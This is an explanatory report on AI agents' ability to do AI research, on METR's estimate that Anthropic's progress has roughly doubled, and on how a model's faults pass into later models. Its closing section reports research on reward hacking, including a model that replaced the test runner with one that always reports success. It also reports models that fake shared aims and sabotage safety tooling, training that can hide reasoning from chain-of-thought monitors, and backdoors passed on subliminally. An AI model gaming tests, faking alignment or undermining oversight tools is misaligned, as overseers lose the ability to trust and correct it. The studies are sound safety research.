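Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions that had no score to improve. They took the questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data that no longer resemble its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8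 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and chips for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission, a method that Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors even found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

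The agents then abandoned those ideas too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and a comparison of three methods, but it settled on the first method after five hours, when it had some positive results. The agent studying tables tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, based on small or artificial tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, a co-author of the original study, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

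The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each could ask a separate AI reviewer to assess its drafts, and over fifteen rounds that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the experts later did. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started again with a new approach, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

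Kirgis and colleagues also gave the question about tables to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Like the earlier agent, it ran experiments that were too small and reported a negative result.

The study covered only two questions, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some members of the research team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Still, the AI reviewers made similar criticisms, so the human reviewers' preferences are unlikely to explain the rejections. A more serious limitation is that no human researchers attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors had worked on them for months, and many capable people might also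 have failed to produce an acceptable paper in under a week.

### Failures on long projects and everyday work

Older models had similar trouble in *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, February 2026). The benchmark takes five conference papers from 2025 and removes each paper's proposed method. The agent has to find its own method that beats earlier ones on the paper's tests, usually within 24 hours. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 runs, and in that run it did better than the paper's original solution. On average, it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between what they could occasionally do and what they did reliably.

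Garikaparthi and colleagues describe agents that were impatient, managed their time badly and trusted weak hypotheses too much. The agents also struggled to coordinate parallel experiments and ran into limits on how much text a model can take in at once. Progress usually stopped after about nine hours.

Newer models keep improving their work for longer. In TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved further after the first 30 hours of chip time, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. ResearchGym's success rates are therefore a poor guide to models in late 2026, although the shadow evaluations found several of the same faults in a newer model.

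Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the standards Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it.

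Poor judgement can spoil competent work, as it did when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. Astra allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have suspected the set-up first, because a missing answer is weak evidence of whether the model could have solved the problem.

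Epoch AI had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one on the first attempt. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models for November, including the two that then led Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the employee standard.

### Why the results differ

| Test | What counted as success | Who or what judged | Result |
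|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step study | A better next step than the researcher's | A Claude model that knew the outcome | 64% for the best model after detours; about 20% for the models where the researcher's move was strong |
| Weak-to-strong project | A larger share of the gap recovered | An automatic score | Agents 97%, two researchers 23% |
| TasteVal | Reaching a score with less chip time | An automatic score | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt |
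| ResearchGym | Beating earlier methods | The original paper's tests | One run in 15 |
| Shadow evaluations | A paper good enough for a leading conference | Authors of the original studies | Two rejections |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | Work of an employee's standard | Epoch AI's rubric for its staff | No model met the standard |

Neither differences between models nor elapsed time explains the contrast between TasteVal and the shadow evaluations. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both rejected papers, yet its multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal put it close to the best expert attempts. A TasteVal run can last five days, and the shadow evaluations lasted six.

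The main difference is probably how soon a model gets feedback on a bad decision. TasteVal returns a score after each experiment, so a poor choice may waste only a few hours of chip time. The agent studying personas had no such score to help it decide whether its first positive result justified dropping the other methods, and it built five more days of work on that decision. A long project is much harder when a mistake on the first day can go unnoticed until the end.

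However, a clear metric does not guarantee success. ResearchGym's agents had one and usually failed. They used older models, and they had to improve on strong published methods, whereas TasteVal gives credit for any progress beyond a weak starting point.

The judges also look for different things. An automatic score cannot show that a question is uninteresting or that a dataset is too narrow to support the conclusion, and those were among the experts' main complaints in the shadow evaluations. Judgements of untested ideas are even less reliable. Kanke cites earlier studies in which expert researchers rated language models' ideas as more novel than human ones, but the models' advantage disappeared after researchers carried out the ideas. The next-step study has the same limitation, because its judge rated steps that nobody had taken.

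### A lasting gap or one more skill

Anthropic considers two readings of this evidence. One is that models may continue to lack judgement, because more data and computing power might not produce whatever separates a great researcher from a competent one. Progress would then need a new idea, such as a different model architecture. The other is that judgement may be a skill that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny.

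The trends in the next-step study and TasteVal suggest that judgement is improving, and the test with hidden metrics offers some support too. Hiding the metric roughly halved both models' multipliers, although one model had started out eight times as efficient as the other. If multipliers keep doubling every three months, a model that loses half its efficiency on messier problems would be only about three months behind. That estimate is based on two models and four tasks, and people still chose the problems.

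TasteVal also contains evidence for a lasting gap. Final scores have improved slowly, and the best submissions mostly tuned or combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas. But they also point out that AI companies may not yet be training models for this skill directly.

Whether companies can do so depends on finding a training signal. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, but it can take months to learn whether a research direction was good. An automatic reviewer that reliably recognised good research could supply the score much sooner. Kirgis and colleagues note that the agents' own reviewer was right to turn down the drafts, but since both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Human preferences are also a noisy signal. In Anthropic's work on TASTE, researchers' initial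 preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time. Discussing the scores and keeping only the confident ones raised agreement to 68%.

People also disagree about how much judgement AI development requires. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Much of that work has clear measures of success, and models already choose experiments well in such cases. Kirgis and colleagues think the ability to answer open questions matters too, but concede that faster AI progress may not require such research.

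There is not yet a trend to extrapolate for models' performance on open questions. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that AI had a 5% chance of being able to turn a dataset into a publishable article by the end of the year, and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run shadow evaluations on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

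## How much faster does AI development become, and how near is a closed loop?

AI development can speed up long before the loop closes. If agents write the code and run the experiments while people still choose the questions, each experiment takes less time from idea to result. The acceleration factor, which measures the overall gain, is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. A factor of 2 means that six months now produce as much progress as a year did before. The factor is hard to estimate because the things companies can easily count, such as lines of code, agent hours and experiments, are inputs to progress and don't measure how much progress results.

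### Eight times the code

The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025 with the arrival of coding agents, and rose faster in 2026 as the agents worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

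If Claude's code is twice as long as an engineer's would have been, eight times as many lines provide only four times as many functions. The extra functions are also less valuable on average. When code took longer to write, a team wrote only the programs it needed most. Now it also writes programs such as a dashboard that few people will use, which has some value but much less than the training code the team would have written anyway.

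Code is also only one part of research. Economists often describe such cases with a Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power that reflects its importance:

research output = code^*a* × other work^(1 − *a*)

If code and all other work matter equally, *a* is 0.5. Eight times as much code, with no change in the other work, then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research output. If half of the lines are padding, output rises by a factor of 4^0.5, or 2. The eightfold rise in code may therefore have come with a large gain in research output, but that gain is probably closer to twofold or threefold than to eightfold, unless AI has also sped up the rest of the work.

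### What staff think of their own speed

Anthropic has also asked its employees how much more productive AI makes them. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports a median answer of 2 times for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimate of about 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview.

Self-reported productivity gains depend on what people take "productive" to mean. An engineer who builds four analysis tools in a week with Claude, and would have needed four weeks alone, can truthfully report a fourfold gain. But if the engineer would have built only the most useful tool without Claude, the gain in useful work may be small.

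Ryan Greenblatt proposes a stricter measure, called serial labour acceleration, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It is how many times faster employees without any AI help would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to get as much done as it does now. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for Mythos Preview was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. Greenblatt also thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

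An earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, had similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed that report and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and pointed to its own research on how badly people estimate such gains.

The best-known example is METR's 2025 trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. According to METR's summary on the website of the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts forecast a cut of 38% to 39%. Instead, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

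These developers used tools from early 2025 on code they knew very well, so their slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. By February 2026, METR (2026) was reporting new data on how AI accelerates developers. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is more relevant to interpreting surveys. People who take twelve hours but believe they took eight overestimate their speed by about half. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their reported gain of 4 times would correspond to an actual gain of about 2.7 times.

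### The work that does not speed up

Even a correct figure for coding would not give the speedup of a whole project, for the same reason that AlphaEvolve's 23% faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. The general formula is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Take a project that used to last one unit of time. A share *h* of the work goes no faster than before, and the rest, 1 − *h*, goes *s* times as fast. The project now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*, so

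speedup = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Suppose a fifth of the work stays as slow as before and the rest goes eight times as fast. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/8 = 0.3 of the original time, a speedup of about 3.3. Speeding up the rest further shrinks the second term towards zero, but the 0.2 remains, so the whole project can't go more than 5 times as fast, even if agents write perfect code instantly.

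If a fifth of the work is not sped up (*h* = 0.2) and the rest is done 8 times faster (*s* = 8), that fifth takes up two thirds of the remaining time. Doubling *s* to 16 raises the overall speedup only from 3.3 to 4, while halving *h* to 0.1 raises it to 4.7. A company with fast coding agents therefore has a strong incentive to hand over some of the work that people still do, such as choosing directions, interpreting results and reviewing what the agents produce. This would not shorten all of the slow work, because a training run that needs three days on the available chips takes that long whoever starts it.

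Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same, which is too strict for research. A team that can implement an idea in an hour may test all five of its ideas instead of debating which one to test. That saves some of the human time in *h*, but requires five times as many experiments and therefore more chips.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring how fast models improve avoids having to value each line of code. If AI speeds up development, successive models should improve faster than they used to. METR looked for this acceleration in a frontier laboratory's data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

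METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

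The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The acceleration factor is the later rate divided by the earlier one. For example, if scores had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 after it, the factor would be 1.9.

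| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; a value near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. Across methods, the estimates range more widely, from 1.1 to 2.9. At the low end, Anthropic would hardly have accelerated, and at the high end, it would have made almost three years of progress at its earlier pace in one year.

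METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with them understates Anthropic's progress. The public data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

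Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. Adding the most recent internal models raised an earlier Anthropic estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower, because it covers only well-specified tasks, and the link to messier work is uncertain. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks. A model that already scores 95% on a test can gain at most five more points, so an index built from such tests could miss some of the acceleration.

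METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the rise, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the jump in late 2025. According to METR, AI working entirely alone cannot yet make major advances in the parts of model training that matter most, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that it might soon do so. So the twofold rate, if it is real, arose while people still led the most important work.

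### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

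According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can therefore debate the AECI estimates but cannot check the evidence behind the 80%. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

METR depends on companies for this kind of access, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect whether it gets access again. It also disclosed that one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

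The access still revealed details missing from Anthropic's public report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a doubling as the threshold for extra precautions.

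### A late jump from a new training method

The rate of progress at Anthropic could have doubled for reasons that have little to do with coding agents. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread opened in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem in text before answering. Agents were still too weak to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025.

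On this view, each company sped up once, and Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the result of starting reasoning training a year later. Epoch AI found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined, so a new training method could plausibly cause an acceleration of this size.

METR's account leaves room for part of this, since it accepts that other factors probably helped in late 2025. The disagreement is over why progress has stayed fast since then. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with the continuing pace are among the redacted material. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.)

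Future data could help show what caused Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models improved at a roughly constant rate after their jump. If a new training method explains Anthropic's acceleration too, its rate should also level off at about twice the old one. If agents are the cause, the rate should keep rising as the agents get better, unless something else holds it back. One year of scores is too little to tell, especially since the estimated speedup ranges from 1.5 to 2.8 times.

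### How much credit belongs to the chips?

Karthik Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but disputes the 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from the fact that research needs both people or agents to produce ideas and code, and chips to test them. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here progress means the rate at which a company improves its algorithms and training methods. Labour includes work by both people and AI, and compute means the chips available for research. Both inputs are measured relative to an earlier level. Because the two exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles progress.

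Suppose AI makes a company's researchers as effective as if they worked four times as fast. With the same chips, progress rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Almost half of the gain disappears because experiments now wait for chips. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress rises by a further factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.4, for a total of 2.9.

An observer who knew only about the AI agents might credit them with the whole 2.9. The formula allows a fairer split. Since the contributions multiply, their logarithms add up:

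- labour: 0.55 × ln 4 = 0.76, or 71% of the total
- compute: 0.45 × ln 2 = 0.31, or 29% of the total

Tadepalli argues that a company would more than double its compute. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, they have about four times as many experiments to run, so the company has good reason to give them four times the chips. When both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting acceleration and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. The other 20% comes from the unrelated factors that METR had set aside.

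METR's finding about training compute does not answer this objection. Denain and Wu explain that before the final training run, companies use compute to run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. A company can expand this earlier work without making its final runs grow any faster. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, quotes an Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

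It is harder to establish how much extra compute the researchers received. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compute and infrastructure cost the company almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But total spending does not show how much went to experiments. Compute was also growing before October 2025, so only growth beyond the earlier trend can explain an acceleration.

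The equal split also assumes that additional chips cost the same as the first ones. But a company may have to buy them in a tight market, or take them from customers and large training runs. It would then expand its research compute by less, and AI would deserve more of the credit. By Barlark's account, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5 times with each doubling. Anthropic may also have been slow to move its chips to research, but Tadepalli thinks this doesn't explain much, because frontier laboratories watch that decision closely.

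Part of the dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic added the chips only because agents had made more experiments worth running, METR could reasonably credit AI with the speedup from both the agents and the chips. But if a government capped research compute while the agents stayed the same, a large part of the speedup would disappear, and Tadepalli's split would be the better guide. Tadepalli considers this an argument for such caps.

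### From faster researchers to faster progress

The same formula can run in the other direction, from the acceleration of AI progress to the gain in labour needed to produce it. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, since companies also use more compute for each generation of models. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of past progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, then

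overall acceleration = 2/3 × (acceleration of algorithms) + 1/3

If labour increases fourfold, algorithmic progress becomes about 2.15 times as fast, by Greenblatt's rounded figure, and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress requires algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast, which takes about 5.3 times as much labour. Greenblatt guesses that Mythos Preview multiplies labour by 1.55, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

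The result depends heavily on the formula's powers, which are uncertain. Greenblatt finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, but also the reverse. Doubling progress takes a gain of 3.7 times if the power for labour is 0.7, and 21 times if it is 0.3. In its statement about Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that a doubling would need roughly ten times the gain it was seeing. If that gain was 4 times, the requirement would be about 40 times. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this figure and asked Anthropic to publish the model behind it.

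Cotra makes a similar calculation using METR's result. If overall progress has doubled because of AI, algorithms are perhaps improving two to three times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weight, the labour gain is the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and estimates a gain of about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from their internal models. The two figures are close, but METR's developer trial is a good reason not to treat self-reports as confirmation.

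These calculations make the doubling METR found more surprising than it may sound. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within a few months, or part of the measured doubling comes from extra research compute, a new training method or the way the index works. Tadepalli's explanation fits, because the more of the acceleration comes from chips, the smaller the gain in labour needed to explain it.

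### Will each round be faster than the last?

Whether a company that has doubled its speed will double it again depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

Suppose that each new generation of models makes researchers twice as effective as the last one did, and that the first generation takes 12 months to build. If each improvement of the same size takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second generation takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. If each takes three times as much work, the second generation takes 18 months and the third takes 27. Each generation increases researchers' effectiveness by the same factor in both cases, but development speeds up only in the first.

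If a chip shortage keeps research compute fixed and progress scales with labour to the power of 0.55, doubling the effectiveness of researchers makes progress only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. The improvement that requires 1.5 times as much work then takes slightly longer than twelve months, so a loop that would have accelerated no longer does. Diminishing returns and limited compute can therefore stop an acceleration together even if neither would do so alone.

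Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this judgement too. One reason METR's view is plausible for 2026 and 2027 is that Anthropic is still expanding its compute very quickly. It would be less plausible if chips or money became scarce.

### Forecasts of a closed loop

Cotra describes the fastest current forecast. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within a year of November 2026. Because this forecast requires each round of AI development to be faster than the last, it is the one most vulnerable to compute limits and diminishing returns. It would be wrong if agents kept getting better but Anthropic's models still improved at only about twice the old rate.

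Extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads, the forecaster Benjamin Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that Anthropic will reach near-full automation by the end of that year. The figures rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and the projected dates depend on the curve drawn through them. A straight line adds about 25 percentage points every six months and reaches 100% in early 2028. New technologies often spread along an S-curve instead, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. An S-curve through the same two points passes 90% in February 2027.

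Two data points cannot show where a curve will flatten. AI will probably take over tasks that are easy to specify and check before those that need research judgement. If the share levelled off at 70% or 80% because people kept making the decisions about direction, Todd's forecast would be wrong even though the early trend was accurate. Even at 100%, the loop would still be open, because these figures measure level 4 of Epoch AI's scale rather than level 5.

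OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Whether it succeeds will depend partly on how it defines "automated AI researcher". By then, its agents could greatly improve on their October 2026 success rates and still fail as researchers if they cannot choose good questions or recognise a worthless result, so judgement is the bottleneck to watch. If experts still reject agents' papers in early 2028 for the reasons they gave in the shadow evaluations, OpenAI will have built a very capable assistant but missed its goal. Anson Ho gives even odds that an AI will turn a dataset into a publishable article by late 2028 or early 2029, which suggests that OpenAI's target is ambitious.

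Data from everyday work give another reason to expect later dates. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. On METR's benchmark tasks, it doubled about every seven months over six years. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of such benchmark results with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's reported work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or roughly three years of progress at the seven-month pace. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

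This helps explain why well-informed people looking at the same months disagree about whether AI is ahead of schedule. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, described AI research automating itself within a few years. Mowshowitz judges that the acceleration at Anthropic is running several months ahead of that scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google observe. Mowshowitz is looking at the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, and Naam at how much ordinary work an agent can finish reliably. Naam's measure is probably more relevant to the closed loop, because an AI system that builds its successor alone has to complete the poorly specified tasks as well.

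Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured. The researchers generally expected AI to move from assisting with development to doing it autonomously, and accepted that recursive improvement was possible. They disagreed about when it would happen and what would follow, and those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. Company researchers may be better informed, because they see unreleased models and internal results that academics do not. But they also work with colleagues who expect rapid progress, and many have a financial stake in it, which may bias their forecasts.

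## How can a model's faults pass into the next model?

A model can pass on its faults long before the loop closes. If model N makes a mistake in the training code it writes, the tests it sets, the data it generates or the results it reports, that mistake can change what model N+1 learns. If nobody notices, it can affect later models as well.

### Bugs in code and data filters

Suppose an agent writes a filter to remove benchmark questions from the training text, but the filter recognises only exact copies. Reworded copies stay in the data, and the next model learns the answers. Its benchmark scores rise, so the team keeps a training recipe that did nothing useful, and the next round of experiments starts from that recipe.

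Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought (CoT) to the reward function in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The CoT is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and monitors read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. If the reward depends on that text, training can teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning and still misbehave. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had the same problem, and Anthropic did not notice for a long time.

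Reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have exposed the error, according to Redwood Research. If 8% of the inputs contain a chain of thought, the chance that none of 100 random inputs contains one is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. But an earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

There is no public evidence that Claude wrote the faulty code. Redwood Research guesses that many groups built training environments in parallel and nobody had the job of checking them all. It expects such errors to become more common as agents take over development, because current models mainly try to do well on whatever a reviewer might check. The damage can also outlast the bug, because developers may use reasoning from an existing model to start training the next one, which could then inherit some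 of the disguised thinking. But Ryan Greenblatt doubts that these accidents are the main reason Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do.

### Tests that reward cheating

Models can help write the tasks and scoring rules for reinforcement learning, but a badly built task can reveal its answer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes repair tasks in which files left over from setup could reveal the correct fix. An agent that finds such a file passes the test without solving the problem, and training then makes that behaviour more likely.

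In the November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested what else a model learns when it learns to cheat in training. They told a model about some ways to cheat, either through invented documents added to its training or through its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, they gave it unrelated tests.

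The model had also become misaligned in several other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. If a company used such a model to build its successor, one set of badly written tests could weaken the tools for catching reward hacking in the next model.

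Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. The models reliably learned to cheat when their instructions described the cheats, but they did not reliably become misaligned. In runs that used only invented documents, the models that learned to cheat had average misalignment scores of about 6% to 13%. Much of that came from one test of whether a model would frame a colleague, on which one model misbehaved 65% of the time. The most extreme examples came from runs in which a configuration mistake had combined the documents with the instructions.

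In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) found almost no broader misalignment in two models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. They gave Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b a wide range of tasks that could be cheated on, without telling them about any of the cheats. Both models learned to cheat, and also cheated on some new tasks. GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Yet both models scored about the same as before on the six misalignment tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. One commenter on the post wrote that several earlier attempts had also failed to produce broader misalignment and had gone unpublished. If so, the published results look more alarming than the full set would.

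Reward hacking therefore does not always make a model misaligned in other ways. The invented documents may have taught Anthropic's model to see cheating as part of a bad character, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov's models may have learned only a collection of tricks. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic's tasks and model are private. Even without wider misalignment, reward hacking is already a problem for AI development, because much of these agents' work is writing code that has to pass tests.

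### Training data written by a model

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless fault that grew over several model generations. The word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of the answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared nearly 80 times as often per answer for them as for everyone else.

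The models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins came from a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the model mentions goblins more often, some of its answers become training examples, and training on them strengthens the habit. Many examples in GPT-5.5's training data mentioned the creatures, and GPT-5.5 mentioned them even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting.

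Searching the data for "goblin" is easy once someone knows the problem, but some traits can pass through data that contain no visible sign of them. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on them. The student had never seen the instruction, but it tended to choose owls when asked for its favourite animal. The researchers also passed on misalignment in this way.

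Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the two models' shared starting point. The teacher's preference for owls corresponds to a small change in its parameters, which also slightly affects the numbers it generates. When a student with the same initial parameters learns to imitate those numbers, its parameters tend to move in a similar direction, so it picks up the preference for owls too.

In later experiments, teachers passed on more than simple preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, used a chess game that a model could win only by cheating. They steered the teacher until it tried to cheat in every game, then trained students on its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular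 trigger. It answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. After training on numbers alone, the student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names.

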